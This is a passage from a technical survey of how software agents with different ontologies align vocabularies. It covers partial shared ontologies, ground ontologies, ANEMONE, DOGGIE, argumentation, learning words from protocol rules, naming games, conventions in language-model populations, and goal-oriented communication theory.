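Correct translations can also be impractical. EDEN's users wanted to ask which contaminants were present at the sites in a particular city. One small database listed the contaminants at each site, and a very large one held detailed measurements from hundreds of monitoring points at a single site. Both fitted the concept "observed contamination", so the query agent fetched everything under that heading, including about a million rows from the large database, which it usually discarded because they concerned the wrong city. The ontology described the meaning of the data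 correctly but included nothing about its volume. The developers fixed the problem by having the agent find the matching sites first and then ask only about them.

### Sharing part of an ontology

Two agents that cannot agree on a whole ontology may still have part of one in common. Stuckenschmidt and Timm, in *Adapting Communication Vocabularies using Shared Ontologies*, describe how an agent can rewrite a request so that it uses only the shared part. In their example, both agents know an ontology of animals with classes such as cow, pig and domestic animal. The sender also has a private ontology with the classes "farm animal" and "pet", and it has recorded how these relate to the shared ones. It wants to ask for information about "farm animals and animals that are not pets", and proceeds as follows:

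1. It checks which terms the other agent knows. "Animal" is shared, but "farm animal" and "pet" are not.
2. It replaces "farm animal" with the shared classes directly below it, which gives "cows or pigs".
3. "Pet" comes after a "not", so the sender replaces it with the shared class directly above it, "domestic animal".
4. It sends a request for "cows or pigs and animals that are not domestic animals", which the receiver can answer.

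The sender has to replace a class it requests with a narrower one and a class it excludes with a broader one. A sender that wants farm animals can ask for cows, since every cow is a farm animal and nothing unwanted will come back. To exclude pets, it has to exclude a class that contains them all, because excluding only some kinds would let other pets through. Stuckenschmidt and Timm prove that every answer to a request rewritten in this way is also an answer to the original.

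The proof does not guarantee that the receiver returns all the answers. For example, the original request covers a police horse, which is an animal but not a pet. The rewritten request misses it because a police horse is a domestic animal but not a cow or a pig. If the shared ontology had no class below "farm animal", the sender would have nothing to replace "farm animal" with, and that part of the request would return an empty result, which is correct but useless.

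The method also relies on the sender's record of how its terms relate to the shared ones. In the paper, this record includes the rule that all farm animals are domestic production animals. The replacement in step 2 also requires the converse, that all domestic production animals are farm animals, or a direct statement that cows and pigs are farm animals. Stuckenschmidt and Timm implemented the rewriting with an existing reasoner but reported no experiment, so it is unknown how many answers the method would lose in practice.

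Nodine and Fowler reached a similar compromise from experience. They let each application take the pieces it needs from several ontologies and add terms of its own. They call an addition safe if a program can convert any record between the old terms and the new one without losing information in either direction. A new unit of concentration is safe if the ontology already has the terms to calculate it. A new class of water pollutants with a concentration attached is unsafe if other agents never recorded concentrations.

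Agents that use only parts of an ontology need to specify which parts. Two agents can truthfully advertise the same ontology and still be unable to communicate because the parts they use do not overlap. FIPA's ontology parameter does not show this mismatch because it gives only the ontology's name. In EDEN, each agent attached to a database therefore advertised exactly which classes and properties it could supply.

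### A ground ontology and a small vocabulary

An agent can keep all of its concepts private if it can define each of them in basic terms that every agent shares. Van Diggelen and colleagues call the set of basic terms a *ground ontology*. Their example has fourteen, such as vehicle, shelter and yellow thing. The camper agent defines one of its campers like this, where ⊓ means "and" and ¬ means "not":

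OneBedCamper ≡ Vehicle ⊓ Shelter ⊓ Over1Ton ⊓ ¬Over2Tons ⊓ ¬ElectronicEquipment ⊓ YellowThing

The phone dealer's agent defines KermitPhone as a green phone and TweetyPhone as a yellow one. With definitions like these, a travel agent's program could match "mobile home" to its own concept of a camper without also matching "mobile phone", despite the similar names.

Agents could send each other full definitions, but the messages would be long. They can instead agree on a *communication vocabulary*, a small set of short names that they define in the ground ontology. In a longer version of the work, van Diggelen, Beun and colleagues (2004), in *Optimal communication vocabularies in the presence of heterogeneous ontologies*, specify how small it can be. The sender may replace its own concept *C* with a more general concept *D* as long as the receiver would draw the same conclusions from both.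 That is, for every concept *E* that the receiver can express, including negated ones:

*C* ⊑ *E* if and only if *D* ⊑ *E*

Suppose the phone dealer offers a KermitPhone to the camper agent. One shared name is enough, for example "conveyance", defined as a vehicle:

1. The dealer's agent sends the message that its product is not a conveyance.
2. The camper agent looks up the definition and concludes that the product is not a vehicle.
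3. All its campers are vehicles, so it concludes that the product is none of them and ignores the offer.

The camper agent would have reached the same conclusion if it had known everything about the KermitPhone. If the dealer had called the phone an artifact, the message would have been true but useless, because campers are artifacts too. How much vocabulary two agents need therefore depends on what the receiver can distinguish. A shop that sells phone covers by colour would need to know more about the product than that it isn't a vehicle.

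This work is theoretical, and the main difficulty is easy to overlook when the ground ontology has only fourteen terms. Developers have to agree on that ontology, and each of them has to define private concepts in its terms. The researchers compare their assumption to SENSUS, a method in which developers build their ontologies on a common one of more than 50,000 concepts.

In *A Mechanism for Discovering Semantic Relationships among Agent Communication Protocols*, Berges, Bermúdez and colleagues apply the same idea to message types. A medical system may have its own message type for changing a medicine's record. If its developers define that type as a kind of FIPA request, an agent from another system can at least recognise that the sender wants something done.

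### Adding terms only when needed

The same group at Utrecht later built ANEMONE, a system that works without a ground ontology. It uses *ontology negotiation*, an approach taken from Bailin and Truszkowski, in which agents first try to communicate with their existing ontologies and exchange parts of them only when this fails. Van Diggelen, Beun and colleagues describe it in *Ontology Negotiation* as combining an ordinary communication protocol with one for aligning ontologies.

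An ANEMONE conversation has three levels. Agents begin by exchanging ordinary messages. If the receiver does not know a term, the sender defines it through terms they have in common. If the definition is not enough, the sender gives examples. In the test, the agents represented news publishers, and the examples were articles. This is how Yahoo's agent told Moreover's agent about an article on the NBA, the American basketball league:

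1. Yahoo's agent describes the article as "Sports", the closest term that both agents already know.
2. Moreover's agent has a category for basketball, which overlaps with "Sports". The description may be too general, so it asks for a more specific one.
3. Yahoo's agent sends "NBA".
4. Moreover's agent does not know the term and asks for a definition.
5. Yahoo's agent replies that NBA is a part of sports news.
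6. This does not settle how NBA relates to basketball, so Moreover's agent asks for examples.
7. Yahoo's agent sends articles that belong under NBA and others that do not.
8. Moreover's agent tests them with its own text classifiers. Its basketball classifier accepts all the NBA articles, and its tennis and boxing classifiers accept none. It concludes that NBA is a kind of basketball.
9. Yahoo's agent sends the original message again with the term "NBA", and Moreover's agent files the article under basketball.

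The exchange took ten messages. Telling Reuters's agent about the NBA took two, because Reuters had no category narrower than "Sports" and asking would not have helped.

In step 8, the receiver calculates two rates for each of its categories. The positive rate is the share of the sender's positive examples that the category's classifier accepts. The negative rate is the share of negative examples that it rejects. The agents in the test used these rules:

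| Positive rate | Negative rate | The receiver's category is |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0.75 | At least 0.75 | Equivalent to the new term |
| At least 0.75 | Below 0.75 | Broader |
| Between 0.4 and 0.75 | At least 0.75 | Narrower |
| Between 0.4 and 0.75 | Below 0.75 | Overlapping |
| 0.4 or less | Any | Separate |

For basketball and NBA, the rates were 1 and 0.51, so basketball was broader. When Yahoo's agent explained "Science News", the rates for Reuters's "Science" were 0.76 and 1, so the two barely counted as equivalent.

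Van Diggelen and colleagues created four agents, for the BBC, Moreover, Reuters and Yahoo, and trained the agents' classifiers on two months of articles, about 200 for each topic. They published nine conversations totalling 54 messages. Five needed examples, one needed only a definition, and three needed neither. Working through a set of examples took around 10 seconds on a computer of the time. Most of the conclusions looked right to the researchers, but they gave no overall score.

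Some of the agents' conclusions were wrong. When Yahoo's agent explained "Sports", Moreover's agent concluded that tennis and boxing were not part of it. The researchers suggested that better-trained classifiers would help, and noted that Yahoo's sports feed might contain no tennis. But the rules in the table would produce this mistake even with perfect classifiers. A perfect tennis classifier accepts only the tennis articles among the sports examples, so the agent will conclude that tennis is not a sport unless tennis makes up more than 40 per cent of sports news. The researchers had chosen tolerant thresholds because a few misfiled articles do little harm. An agent that spends money would need stricter thresholds, and would then more often conclude only that two terms overlap.

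The agents started with only one shared concept, "article", which was the most general. But they also shared the message protocol, the five relations used in definitions, RSS (a standard format that let them read each other's articles), and English. The researchers pointed out that if a French agent had explained its science topic with French articles, Yahoo's agent would not have recognised it as science.

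### Teaching a concept by example

An earlier system, DOGGIE, relied on examples from the start. Williams, in *Learning to Share Meaning in a Multi-Agent System*, designed it for agents whose users sort web pages into bookmark folders. One user might file the USA Today website under "Newspaper" and another under "Web News". Each agent learns rules that predict which folder a page belongs in. Suppose the first agent wants to know whether the second has anything like its "Newspaper" folder:

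1. It sends the name of the folder and the addresses of ten pages from it.
2. The second agent applies its own rules, and eight of the pages fit "Web News", a share of 0.8.
3. It compares this with how often the rules for "Web News" were right about its own pages, say 0.7. Since 0.8 is higher, it replies that it knows the concept and sends addresses from its own folder. Below 0.3 (1 minus 0.7) it would have replied that it did not know the concept, and in between that it might.
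4. The first agent tests the pages it receives against its rules for "Newspaper".
5. If enough of them fit, it records that the second agent knows "Newspaper" as "Web News", and directs later questions there.

The learned rules were sometimes odd. One assigned a page to a folder about dogs if the page contained the word "because" but not "danny".

Williams tested groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents on categories from a web directory. Each category had ten pages, and each agent had a different name for its version of the category. Precision, the share of retrieved concepts that were relevant, was between 0.022 and 0.047. Recall, the share of relevant concepts found, was between 0.116 and 0.17. The figures were low partly because the agents began by asking others about concepts that those others might not have. In a related test with unchanged names, precision rose to 1 once the agents had learned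 whom to ask.

That perfect score does not show that the matches were correct, because Williams counted a concept as relevant if an agent's own comparison had classed it as known. If two agents wrongly matched "Newspaper" with "Magazines", the error would count as a success.

When a DOGGIE agent was unsure, an addition to the method let it look for words that could stand in for a missing one. A page without "methods", for example, might still count as having it if it contained "this" and "management". With eight agents, this raised precision in finding similar concepts from 0.034 to 0.085 and recall from 0.126 to 0.336. DOGGIE still treated two concepts as either similar or not, whereas ANEMONE could also record that one was narrower than the other.

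Both agents in DOGGIE needed access to the same pages, and Williams assumed that they perceived the pages without error. Kondylidis, Tiddi and ten Teije (2023) make a similar assumption in *Establishing Shared Query Understanding in an Open Multi-Agent System*, where agents with different ontologies and incomplete databases learned to query each other. The agents succeeded by using examples that appeared in both databases, about which they could expect to have similar knowledge.

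### Arguing over a correspondence

A matching program may propose a correspondence that suits one agent but not the other. Laera, Tamma and colleagues therefore developed a formal framework in which agents can negotiate over the program's proposals and reach a consensus (*Agent-based argumentation for ontology alignments*, 2006). Euzenat, Laera and colleagues based similar negotiations on standard agent technology and thought that web services could use them too (*Negotiation/argumentation techniques among agents complying to different ontologies*, 2006).

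A dialogue about cartridges might go like this. The buyer's ontology has the term "price", and the seller's has "net price" and "gross price".

1. The seller's agent proposes that "price" corresponds to "net price", because a matching program found the names and the definitions similar.
2. The buyer's agent objects. In its records the charge for one item always equals the price, but on an old invoice from this seller the net price was 100 and the charge was 120.
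3. The seller's agent withdraws the proposal and suggests "gross price", which was 120 on the same invoice.
4. The buyer's agent has no objection, and both record the correspondence.

The outcome depends on how the agents weigh different kinds of reasons. A buyer that trusted similar names more than old invoices would have accepted the first proposal, and the agents would have agreed on a wrong match. Argument helps only if at least one side has evidence against a bad match and gives it enough weight. The agents also need a common way to state proposals and objections, and in this dialogue they had to share an understanding of "charge" and "invoice".

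Competing companies may not want their agents to reveal a whole ontology, since its terms can show what a company is working on. The agents can limit the argument to the few terms that the current task requires.

### What language models change

ANEMONE was designed on the assumption that a concept's name gives a program no information. Its agents could learn no more from "Ball & Racquet Games" than from the letter *c*, so they needed examples. A language model can use the names to propose that NBA is a kind of basketball, or that a mobile home is a camper, before the agents exchange any examples. It could also have flagged the conclusion that tennis is not a sport as doubtful.

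But names and general knowledge show only how people usually use a word. Van Diggelen and colleagues made this objection to matching with WordNet, a large database of English words. In their account, Reuters was an American company, so its "International" category included news about the United Kingdom, while the BBC treated British news as domestic. The correct match therefore depends on the publisher. Similarly, a model cannot determine from the word "site" and its usual meaning whether a database follows the Environmental Protection Agency's usage or the Department of Defense's. It would need the records, or documentation that explains them.

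Large ontologies also have too many pairs of classes to check one by one. The two medical ontologies on which Mascardi and colleagues tested their agents give 24 million pairs. If a model took a tenth of a second to check each pair, it would need about four weeks. A simpler program could first select the ten most likely matches for each of the 3,700 classes in the smaller ontology. The model would then need about an hour, but it could not find any match that the simpler program had left out.

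A sensible approach would be for the model to propose correspondences and the agents to test them on examples, as in ANEMONE. The model's mistakes would mostly concern local usage, which examples can expose. General knowledge can often correct the mistakes of a classifier with little training data.

### What the agents still have to share

Van Diggelen and colleagues observed that every fully automatic way of aligning ontologies still requires some common ground, such as shared basic terms, shared instances or objects that both agents can point to. We can test how much each kind of common ground helps with the example of the seller who quotes 21 dollars for a cartridge and then charges 25.20 because its prices exclude tax.

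| Method | What the agents must already share | Would it reveal the difference over tax? |
|---|---|---|
| Partly shared ontology | The shared part and the language it is written in | Only if the shared part separates prices with tax from prices without, and the seller has linked its own term to the right one |
| Ground ontology | The basic terms behind every definition | Only if tax is one of them and the seller's definition mentions it |
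| ANEMONE | A protocol, and things that both can examine | Not from a list of prices, because the numbers look alike |
| DOGGIE | Documents that both can open | Not from price lists, but possibly from invoices |
| Argument | A way to state proposals and reasons | Yes, if one agent has an old invoice and uses it |

The first two methods, like an ordinary shared ontology, require somebody to have thought of tax in advance. The others let the agents discover a difference that nobody foresaw, but only if their examples contain evidence of it.

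The seller could, for instance, explain "price" by sending records of past sales, each with a price, a quantity and a charge. The buyer's agent expects the charge to equal the price times the quantity, so it would reject every record, including the one with a price of 21 dollars, a quantity of 1 and a charge of 25.20 dollars. The positive rate would be 0, and the agent would conclude that the seller means something else by "price". The two agents can find and repair this mismatch only because they already agree on what "quantity" and "charge" mean and on how to read the records.

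These methods reduce what agents must share in advance and let developers choose which part to standardise. In *Developing Semantically Interoperable E-Commerce Systems*, Van Diggelen and Dignum argue for combining several of them in one protocol. The experience with ANEMONE suggests starting with a common format. The news publishers would never have agreed on a set of topics, but they had already adopted a common format for articles. Similarly, sellers who will not agree on what a price includes may accept a common format for invoices, and an agent can then read the invoices to work out what each seller's prices include.

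## Can agents interact reliably with no shared vocabulary at all?

The buyer and the seller who compared invoices already agreed on what "quantity" and "charge" meant. The hardest case is two agents with no words in common and no language in which to ask what a word means. People sometimes cope with this. An English speaker who keeps going back to an Italian bar will eventually learn to order wine, because customers and waiters mostly agree on how ordering a drink works. Researchers have given programs a similar ability in several ways, but the programs always shared something else that made up for the missing words.

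### Learning from conversations that end well

Most methods for matching ontologies run before the agents start their task. In *An Interaction-Based Approach to Semantic Alignment*, Atencia and Schorlemmer instead let agents start talking first and work out meanings from the conversations that succeed. In their main example, a customer's agent books a trip through a travel agency's agent. Each agent follows its own flowchart of permitted conversations, and the two use different terms.

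Suppose the customer's agent opens with a request for "accommodation", a term missing from the vocabulary of the agency's program. The program's flowchart allows only a request for "flight" or "hotel" at that point, so it has two candidates, however large its vocabulary is. The conversation can reach an end that both sides recognise only if the program guesses "hotel", because after "flight" the two flowcharts no longer match. The program counts how often each guess occurred in a successful conversation and uses these counts to improve later guesses. It ignores failed conversations, because it is hard to tell which guess caused the failure, or which agent made it.

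Atencia and Schorlemmer tested the method on five artificial flowcharts with between 5 and 80 different messages. After at most 256 conversations, the agents had learned enough to succeed about 80 per cent of the time. They failed less often when the flowcharts used more message types, because a request can only match another request, which leaves fewer candidates.

These agents still shared a good deal, including message types, role names, a content language and a small protocol for dealing with unknown words. "Success" meant only that both agents had reached the end of their flowcharts. Kondylidis and colleagues object that this ignores the outcome. Two agents could finish a booking and still leave the traveller with a room on the wrong date.

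### Learning from what the rules forbid

Chocron and Schorlemmer (2020), in *Vocabulary Alignment in Openly Specified Interactions*, removed most of these common elements and kept only the knowledge of how to perform a task. They also replaced the flowcharts, which fix the order of the messages, with rules that merely exclude some conversations. The rules are in linear temporal logic, which has operators for "always" (G), "eventually" (F) and "next" (X). Two rules for a bar might be:

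- G(*beer* → F *size?*): if the customer orders beer, the waiter must ask for the size at some later point.
- G(X *pint* → *size?*): the customer may say "pint" only directly after the waiter has asked for the size.

Both agents must know which task they are performing, and their rules for it must be *compatible*, meaning that some word-for-word translation turns the conversations one agent's rules allow into exactly those the other's allow. The same translation must work for every task. If the waiter's rules forbid ordering beer and wine together and the customer's do not, their rules are incompatible. The agents also know who is speaking, and they treat a long silence as the end of the conversation.

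An agent that hears a foreign word gives each of its own words a weight, which represents its confidence that this is what the foreign word means. The weights add up to 1. The agent then checks each candidate against the rules and updates its weight:

- If the rules forbid the candidate at this point, new weight = old weight × (1 − *s*).
- Otherwise, the weight stays the same.

Finally, it rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 again. The number *s* is the agent's confidence that both sides have understood everything said so far. If the agent were certain of this, *s* would be 1 and a forbidden candidate's weight would drop to zero. But a candidate may seem forbidden only because of an earlier misunderstanding, so the simplest version of the method sets *s* to 0.3.

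In a small example adapted from the paper, an Italian customer orders from an English-speaking waiter. The customer can say five things in Italian, and the waiter's words for them are beer, wine, water, pint and half pint. Under the rules, the customer can name a drink only after the waiter asks "To drink?" and a size only after "Size?".

1. The waiter asks "To drink?", which the customer has already learned to understand, and the customer says "birra".
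2. The waiter has never heard the word, so it gives each of the five candidates a weight of 0.2.
3. The rules forbid naming a size at this point. The waiter multiplies the weights of "pint" and "half pint" by 0.7, which gives 0.14 each.
4. The weights now add up to 0.88. Dividing by this total gives 0.227 for each drink and 0.159 for each size.
5. The three drinks are tied, so the waiter picks one at random and has one chance in three of bringing a beer.

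This exchange tells the waiter that "birra" is probably a drink, but not which one. For that, it needs tasks with different rules. Suppose the customer next orders "birra" at a party where, as both agents know, nobody may order wine, and then at a festival where nobody may order water. The weights change as follows:

| Candidate for "birra" | Start | After the bar | After the party | After the festival |
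|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer | 0.200 | 0.227 | 0.272 | 0.324 |
| Wine | 0.200 | 0.227 | 0.190 | 0.227 |
| Water | 0.200 | 0.227 | 0.272 | 0.227 |
| Pint | 0.200 | 0.159 | 0.133 | 0.111 |
| Half pint | 0.200 | 0.159 | 0.133 | 0.111 |

At the party, the waiter has an even chance of bringing the right drink. At the festival, it can choose only between beer and wine, and it already gives beer more weight, so it brings a beer. Nobody tells the waiter whether a drink was correct, so it learns only by ruling out what the customer could not have meant.

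The method can therefore separate two words only if some task has different rules for them. If the customer says "media" after "Size?", the waiter can tell that it is a size. But "pint" and "half pint" are allowed in the same places, so the waiter can't learn which one it means, however often the customer visits this bar. Similarly, the seller who leaves tax out of its prices quotes them at the right point in the conversation and breaks no rule about the order of messages, so an agent could correctly translate the seller's word as "price" and never discover that it excludes tax.

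### Finding out which guess was wrong

Suppose the waiter took "acqua" (water) to mean wine. When the customer then says "birra", the rule against ordering beer with wine seems to exclude beer, the correct meaning. The simple version lowers beer's weight by the usual 30 per cent.

In a second version, which Chocron and Schorlemmer call the reasoning strategy, the agent checks which rule the candidate would break. If the rule involves an earlier foreign word, the agent reduces the candidate's weight in proportion to its confidence in that earlier translation. With five words, the reduction is one-fifth of that confidence. A waiter that was 90 per cent sure that "acqua" meant wine would subtract 0.18 from the weight of beer, and one that was 25 per cent sure would subtract 0.05. If the violation is certain, the candidate's weight drops to zero. This happens, for example, when a rule requires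 a word to come directly after a question from the waiter but the customer spoke last.

Neither version learns directly from rules that require something to happen eventually, such as asking for the size after an order of beer. An agent can tell that such a rule has been broken only when the conversation is over, and by then it does not know whether the other agent had finished or was stuck. Chocron and Schorlemmer tried rewarding or penalising translations based on these rules, but this improved the results little and sometimes made them worse.

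### How many conversations it takes

In the main experiments, each agent had a vocabulary of 12 words, and pairs of agents held 300 conversations under randomly generated rules. In most cases they found the complete translation in fewer than 200. A smaller experiment, with 8 words, compared both versions with a purely logical agent, which lists every possible translation and crosses out those that the rules exclude. The table shows the average number of conversations the agents needed to find the complete translation.

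| Rules per task | Simple version | Reasoning version | Logical agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 216 | 164 | 311 |
| 8 | 149 | 112 | 204 |
| 10 | 126 | 96 | 158 |

More rules speed up learning because they exclude more candidates. The logical agent is slower because it learns nothing from uncertain evidence. It also needs far more memory. There are 40,320 possible translations with 8 words and 479 million with 12, while the other two versions need only 144 weights for 12 words.

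Agents become useful before they know every word. In an earlier paper with the same title, Chocron and Schorlemmer (2017) measured how long they took to reach an F-score of 0.8 with 10 words. The F-score combines the precision and recall of an agent's translations in one number:

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With 12 rules, the reasoning version took 33 conversations and the simple version took 47. With 6 rules, the reasoning version took 139, and the simple version had still not succeeded after 200.

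Once an agent has heard all ten foreign words, an F-score of 0.8 means it has eight of them right. If a conversation uses five of the ten words, chosen at random, the chance that the agent knows all five is (8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6), or about 22 per cent. In some of the other conversations, the rules would correct the agent by excluding a wrong translation, but many would still contain a mistake. Learning also slows towards the end, because the agent makes fewer mistakes to learn from.

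### Repairing a faulty alignment

An agent can also start from a dictionary or the output of a matching program and use the same updates to correct it. Even a good dictionary can be wrong for a particular task. In Chocron and Schorlemmer's example, an Italian dictionary may translate *media* as "half" and *piccola* as "small", but in the bar a *media* is a pint and a *piccola* is a half pint. An English speaker who relied on the dictionary to order a half pint would ask for a *media* and get a pint.

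The researchers gave agents starting alignments of varying precision and recall. Higher precision helped, but for a given precision, agents did worse when recall was higher, because an alignment with more right pairs and the same precision also has more wrong ones. For 12 words, a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 0.5 mean 6 right pairs and 24 wrong ones, while a recall of 1 means 12 right pairs and 48 wrong ones. The harm from the extra wrong pairs outweighed the benefit of the extra right ones. The reasoning version coped much better with such alignments, probably because it can discard a pair completely.

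Learning also works if only one agent does it. In one experiment, an agent learned the translation even though its partner kept choosing at random among the permitted meanings of each word it heard. This matters for a newcomer to an open system, because an established community is unlikely to learn the newcomer's words.

All of these results, though, come from artificial rules and small vocabularies. The researchers had planned to test 80 words, but checking the rules before every message made the conversations too slow. Even a modest online shop would need a much larger vocabulary than those they tested.

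### Inventing common words

Agents that share no words could also invent some together. Luc Steels explored this from the 1990s with *language games*, in which simulated agents or robots talk about objects they can all perceive. They start without names for the objects but can point at them, so each agent can tell whether another means the same object.

In a simplified version called the minimal naming game, the agents have to name a single object. A speaker chooses a word it knows for the object, or invents one. If the hearer knows the word, both agents forget all their other words for the object. If not, the hearer adds it to its list. With three agents, A, B and C, a game might go like this:

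1. A invents "bolima" and says it to B. B does not know it and adds it.
2. C invents "tagu" and says it to B, which now knows both words.
3. A says "bolima" to B. B knows it, so both keep "bolima" and B forgets "tagu".
4. B says "bolima" to C, which adds it to "tagu".
5. A says "bolima" to C. C knows it and forgets "tagu", so all three agents now use the same word.

Large populations also come to agree in this way, although no agent sees the whole group or decides for it. But the structure of the group can prevent agreement. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) summarises experiments with people in which groups settled on one name when anyone could meet anyone, but not when people met only a few fixed neighbours.

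Steels's agents had to start with the same senses, a shared physical space and knowledge of the game's rules. This approach suits robots in a room better than a buyer and a seller exchanging messages over the internet, who cannot point to a price without tax to show each other what the term means.

### Conventions among language models

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had agents based on language models play a naming game. In each round, two of the 24 agents each picked a letter from the same list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent could see the results of its last five games, but its prompt did not mention that it belonged to a group. With three of the four models tested, every agent was using the same letter by about the fifteenth round. Llama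 2, the least advanced model, took longer. Agents also reached agreement in groups of 200 and with lists of 26 letters.

Some letters won more often than others, even when individual agents had no initial preference. Given only Q and M, agents based on Llama 3.1 chose each about half the time in their first game. After two failures, they favoured M, choosing it 85 per cent of the time if they had played M and then Q, and 55 per cent of the time if they had played Q and then M. Over many games, this bias pushed the groups towards M.

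Later simulations used choices recorded from the models, because running the models for thousands of agents would take too much computing. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that, above a certain group size, every group that settled on a word settled on the same one. This size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. Large groups based on Llama never settled on a word when the choice was between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more". *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that above this size the result should not count as a norm, because repeated runs no longer produce different conventions.

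Researchers dispute whether the agents really develop conventions. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, gave 14 models the rules of the game and asked what they recalled. Most recognised a coordination game and identified repeating a successful choice as the best move, so they could have been reproducing their training data. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that the models all classified it as a two-player game. If each agent had stuck to the first letter that worked with one partner, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the group would never have agreed.

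The reply seems right about the group, but the objection still matters for agents from different makers. In each of these experiments, all the agents ran on the same model, so they shared whatever it had learned about such games. They also shared the English prompt, the list of letters and the scoring. The agents learned which letter to say, but the letters did not stand for anything, so there was no meaning to misunderstand.

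A convention that grows out of use is also easy to change without notice. Flint Ashery and colleagues added stubborn agents, which always used a different letter, and measured how many it took to convert the rest. The share ranged from 2 per cent to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. The lowest figure came from groups of 48, where it amounts to one agent. Passaro and colleagues found that the share also depends on the stubborn agents' position. In networks where a few agents had far more contacts than the others, the median share was 3 per cent if the stubborn agents held those central positions, 16 per cent if they were placed at random, and 35 per cent if they had the fewest contacts. Developers can compare two versions of a written ontology, but a newcomer to one of these groups would have to notice the change from the other agents' behaviour.

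### Agreeing on decisions without the same ontology

In *Knowledge Improvement and Diversity under Interaction-Driven Adaptation of Learned Ontologies*, Bourahla, Atencia and Euzenat (2021) let agents change their ontologies instead of their words. Each agent first learned from examples how to classify objects and what decision to take about each class, and the researchers turned what it had learned into an ontology. Pairs of agents then considered an object together. If they disagreed about the decision, one adapted its ontology so that they would agree.

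Disagreements became rarer, and the agents' knowledge of their environment usually became more accurate too. But the agents did not necessarily end up with the same ontology, even when they began to succeed together.

For example, suppose two agents sort fruit and should sell only firm, unspotted pieces. Agent A first separates spotted fruit from unspotted, then divides the unspotted fruit into soft and firm. Agent B first separates soft fruit from firm, then divides the firm fruit into spotted and unspotted. They make the same decision about every piece, so neither has a reason to change, but only A has a class of all spotted fruit.

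In Gruber's terms, both agents' actions fit one definition of saleable fruit, which is enough for this task. The difference matters if the task changes. If the owner decides to make jam from soft fruit without spots, A already has a class for that fruit. B groups all soft fruit together, so it will send spotted pieces to the jam until somebody corrects it. A record of successful interactions is therefore good evidence that agents will agree on similar tasks, but weaker evidence about new ones.

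These agents could consider the same objects, recognise the same properties and choose from the same set of decisions, so they did not have to learn each other's language from scratch.

### A general theory of talking to strangers

Juba and Sudan (2008), in *Universal Semantic Communication I*, asked whether an agent could get help from a partner about whose language it knows nothing at all. Goldreich, Juba and Sudan (2012) extended the answer to a wide range of goals in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication*. They call the agent that wants something the *user* and its partner the *server*. The theory relies on three definitions:

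- A server is *helpful* for a goal if some user strategy would reach the goal with it, whatever messages the server has received before.
- *Sensing* is a test that the user applies to what it has seen so far, with the result "yes" or "no". It is *safe* if, apart from a small chance of error, it gives "yes" only when the user has reached the goal.
- Sensing is *viable* if, for every helpful server, some strategy leads to a "yes".

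If a user's sensing is safe and viable, a single universal strategy will achieve the user's goal with every helpful server. The user does not need to know or identify the server's language.

Suppose the user wants the prime factors of a very large number, and the server can find them but expects the request in an unknown form. The user can multiply whatever numbers come back and check the product, so its sensing is safe. It then proceeds as follows:

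1. It lists all possible strategies, which are just computer programs, from the shortest to the longest.
2. It runs each one for a limited time and tests the result.
3. If none of them leads to a "yes", it starts again with more time and longer programs.
4. It stops at the first "yes".

The server is helpful and the sensing is viable, so some program on the list leads to a "yes", and the user will eventually run it for long enough to get that answer. The user can trust the first "yes", even if it comes from an unexpected program, because the sensing is safe.

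The drawback is that the search time grows exponentially with the length of the program the user needs, because there are 2^ℓ programs of ℓ bits. If each attempt took one second, trying every 20-bit program would take about 12 days, and trying every 40-bit program would take about 35,000 years. A cleverer search cannot avoid this in general, because a server might ignore everyone who does not begin with a particular *k*-bit password. A user with no clue to the password would have to try half of the 2^*k* possibilities on average.

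Any shared background reduces the number of attempts needed, because the user can try the most likely strategies first. If each guess has a one in ten chance of being right, the user needs ten attempts on average. Similarly, Chocron and Schorlemmer's waiter is quick because the rules of the bar narrow the search to a few words.

In this theory, a user can reach its goal without understanding the server. It may obtain the right factors without knowing what the server's messages mean, and the strategy that worked may be useless for a different request.

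### When there is no room for mistakes

In each of these methods, the agents make mistakes and must be able to carry on afterwards. A waiter that brings the wrong drink, for example, can try again the next day. Goldreich, Juba and Sudan state this condition explicitly. Their theory concerns *forgiving* goals, which the user can still reach whatever has happened so far. Buying a book from a shop that accepts returns is a forgiving goal, but slowing a spacecraft into orbit around Mars is not.

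Chocron and Schorlemmer suggest that agents could practise first, then use what they have learned in real transactions. Practice can require few resources, since no people need to take part, but it has to include whatever would reveal a mistake. Suppose a seller lets other agents practise on a copy of its shop that ships nothing and charges nobody. A buyer's agent could learn there which word accepts an offer and which rejects it, but it could learn that the seller adds 20 per cent tax only if the shop also sent realistic invoices.

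Some agents also meet only once, and a hundred practice conversations make little sense for a single purchase. In other cases, agents learn of a mistake too late to trace it to a particular word. For example, a traveller may not notice the wrong date on a hotel booking until months after two agents completed it.

Trial and error is therefore a suitable way for an agent to learn a new seller's words for searching and comparing products, where a wrong guess only means another search, but not the seller's terms for price, quantity and payment.

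## Do language-model agents still need a shared ontology?

Two language-model agents start with far more in common than the waiter and the customer who had to learn each other's words. Both can read English and have learned from a lot of text how people usually use its words. A reply of "12.50" would have stopped Caire's book buyer, but a language-model agent can read "12.50 each plus VAT, in packs of ten" and work out the cost of a pack, even if its developer never expected that form of reply.

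Much of the ontology that developers once kept in their heads has therefore moved into trained models and prompts. In a shopping agent, the model, rather than the programmer, now recognises the fare, and the developer writes a prompt supplying facts the model could not have learned, such as the company's refund policy. This ontology covers far more than any one developer's assumptions did, but it is still implicit, because nobody can read a model's weights to find out how it interprets "price". It also lacks whatever people never wrote down. If the seller's staff all know that prices exclude VAT and nobody mentions it, the buyer's model can only guess whether a price includes it.

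### One request to book a flight

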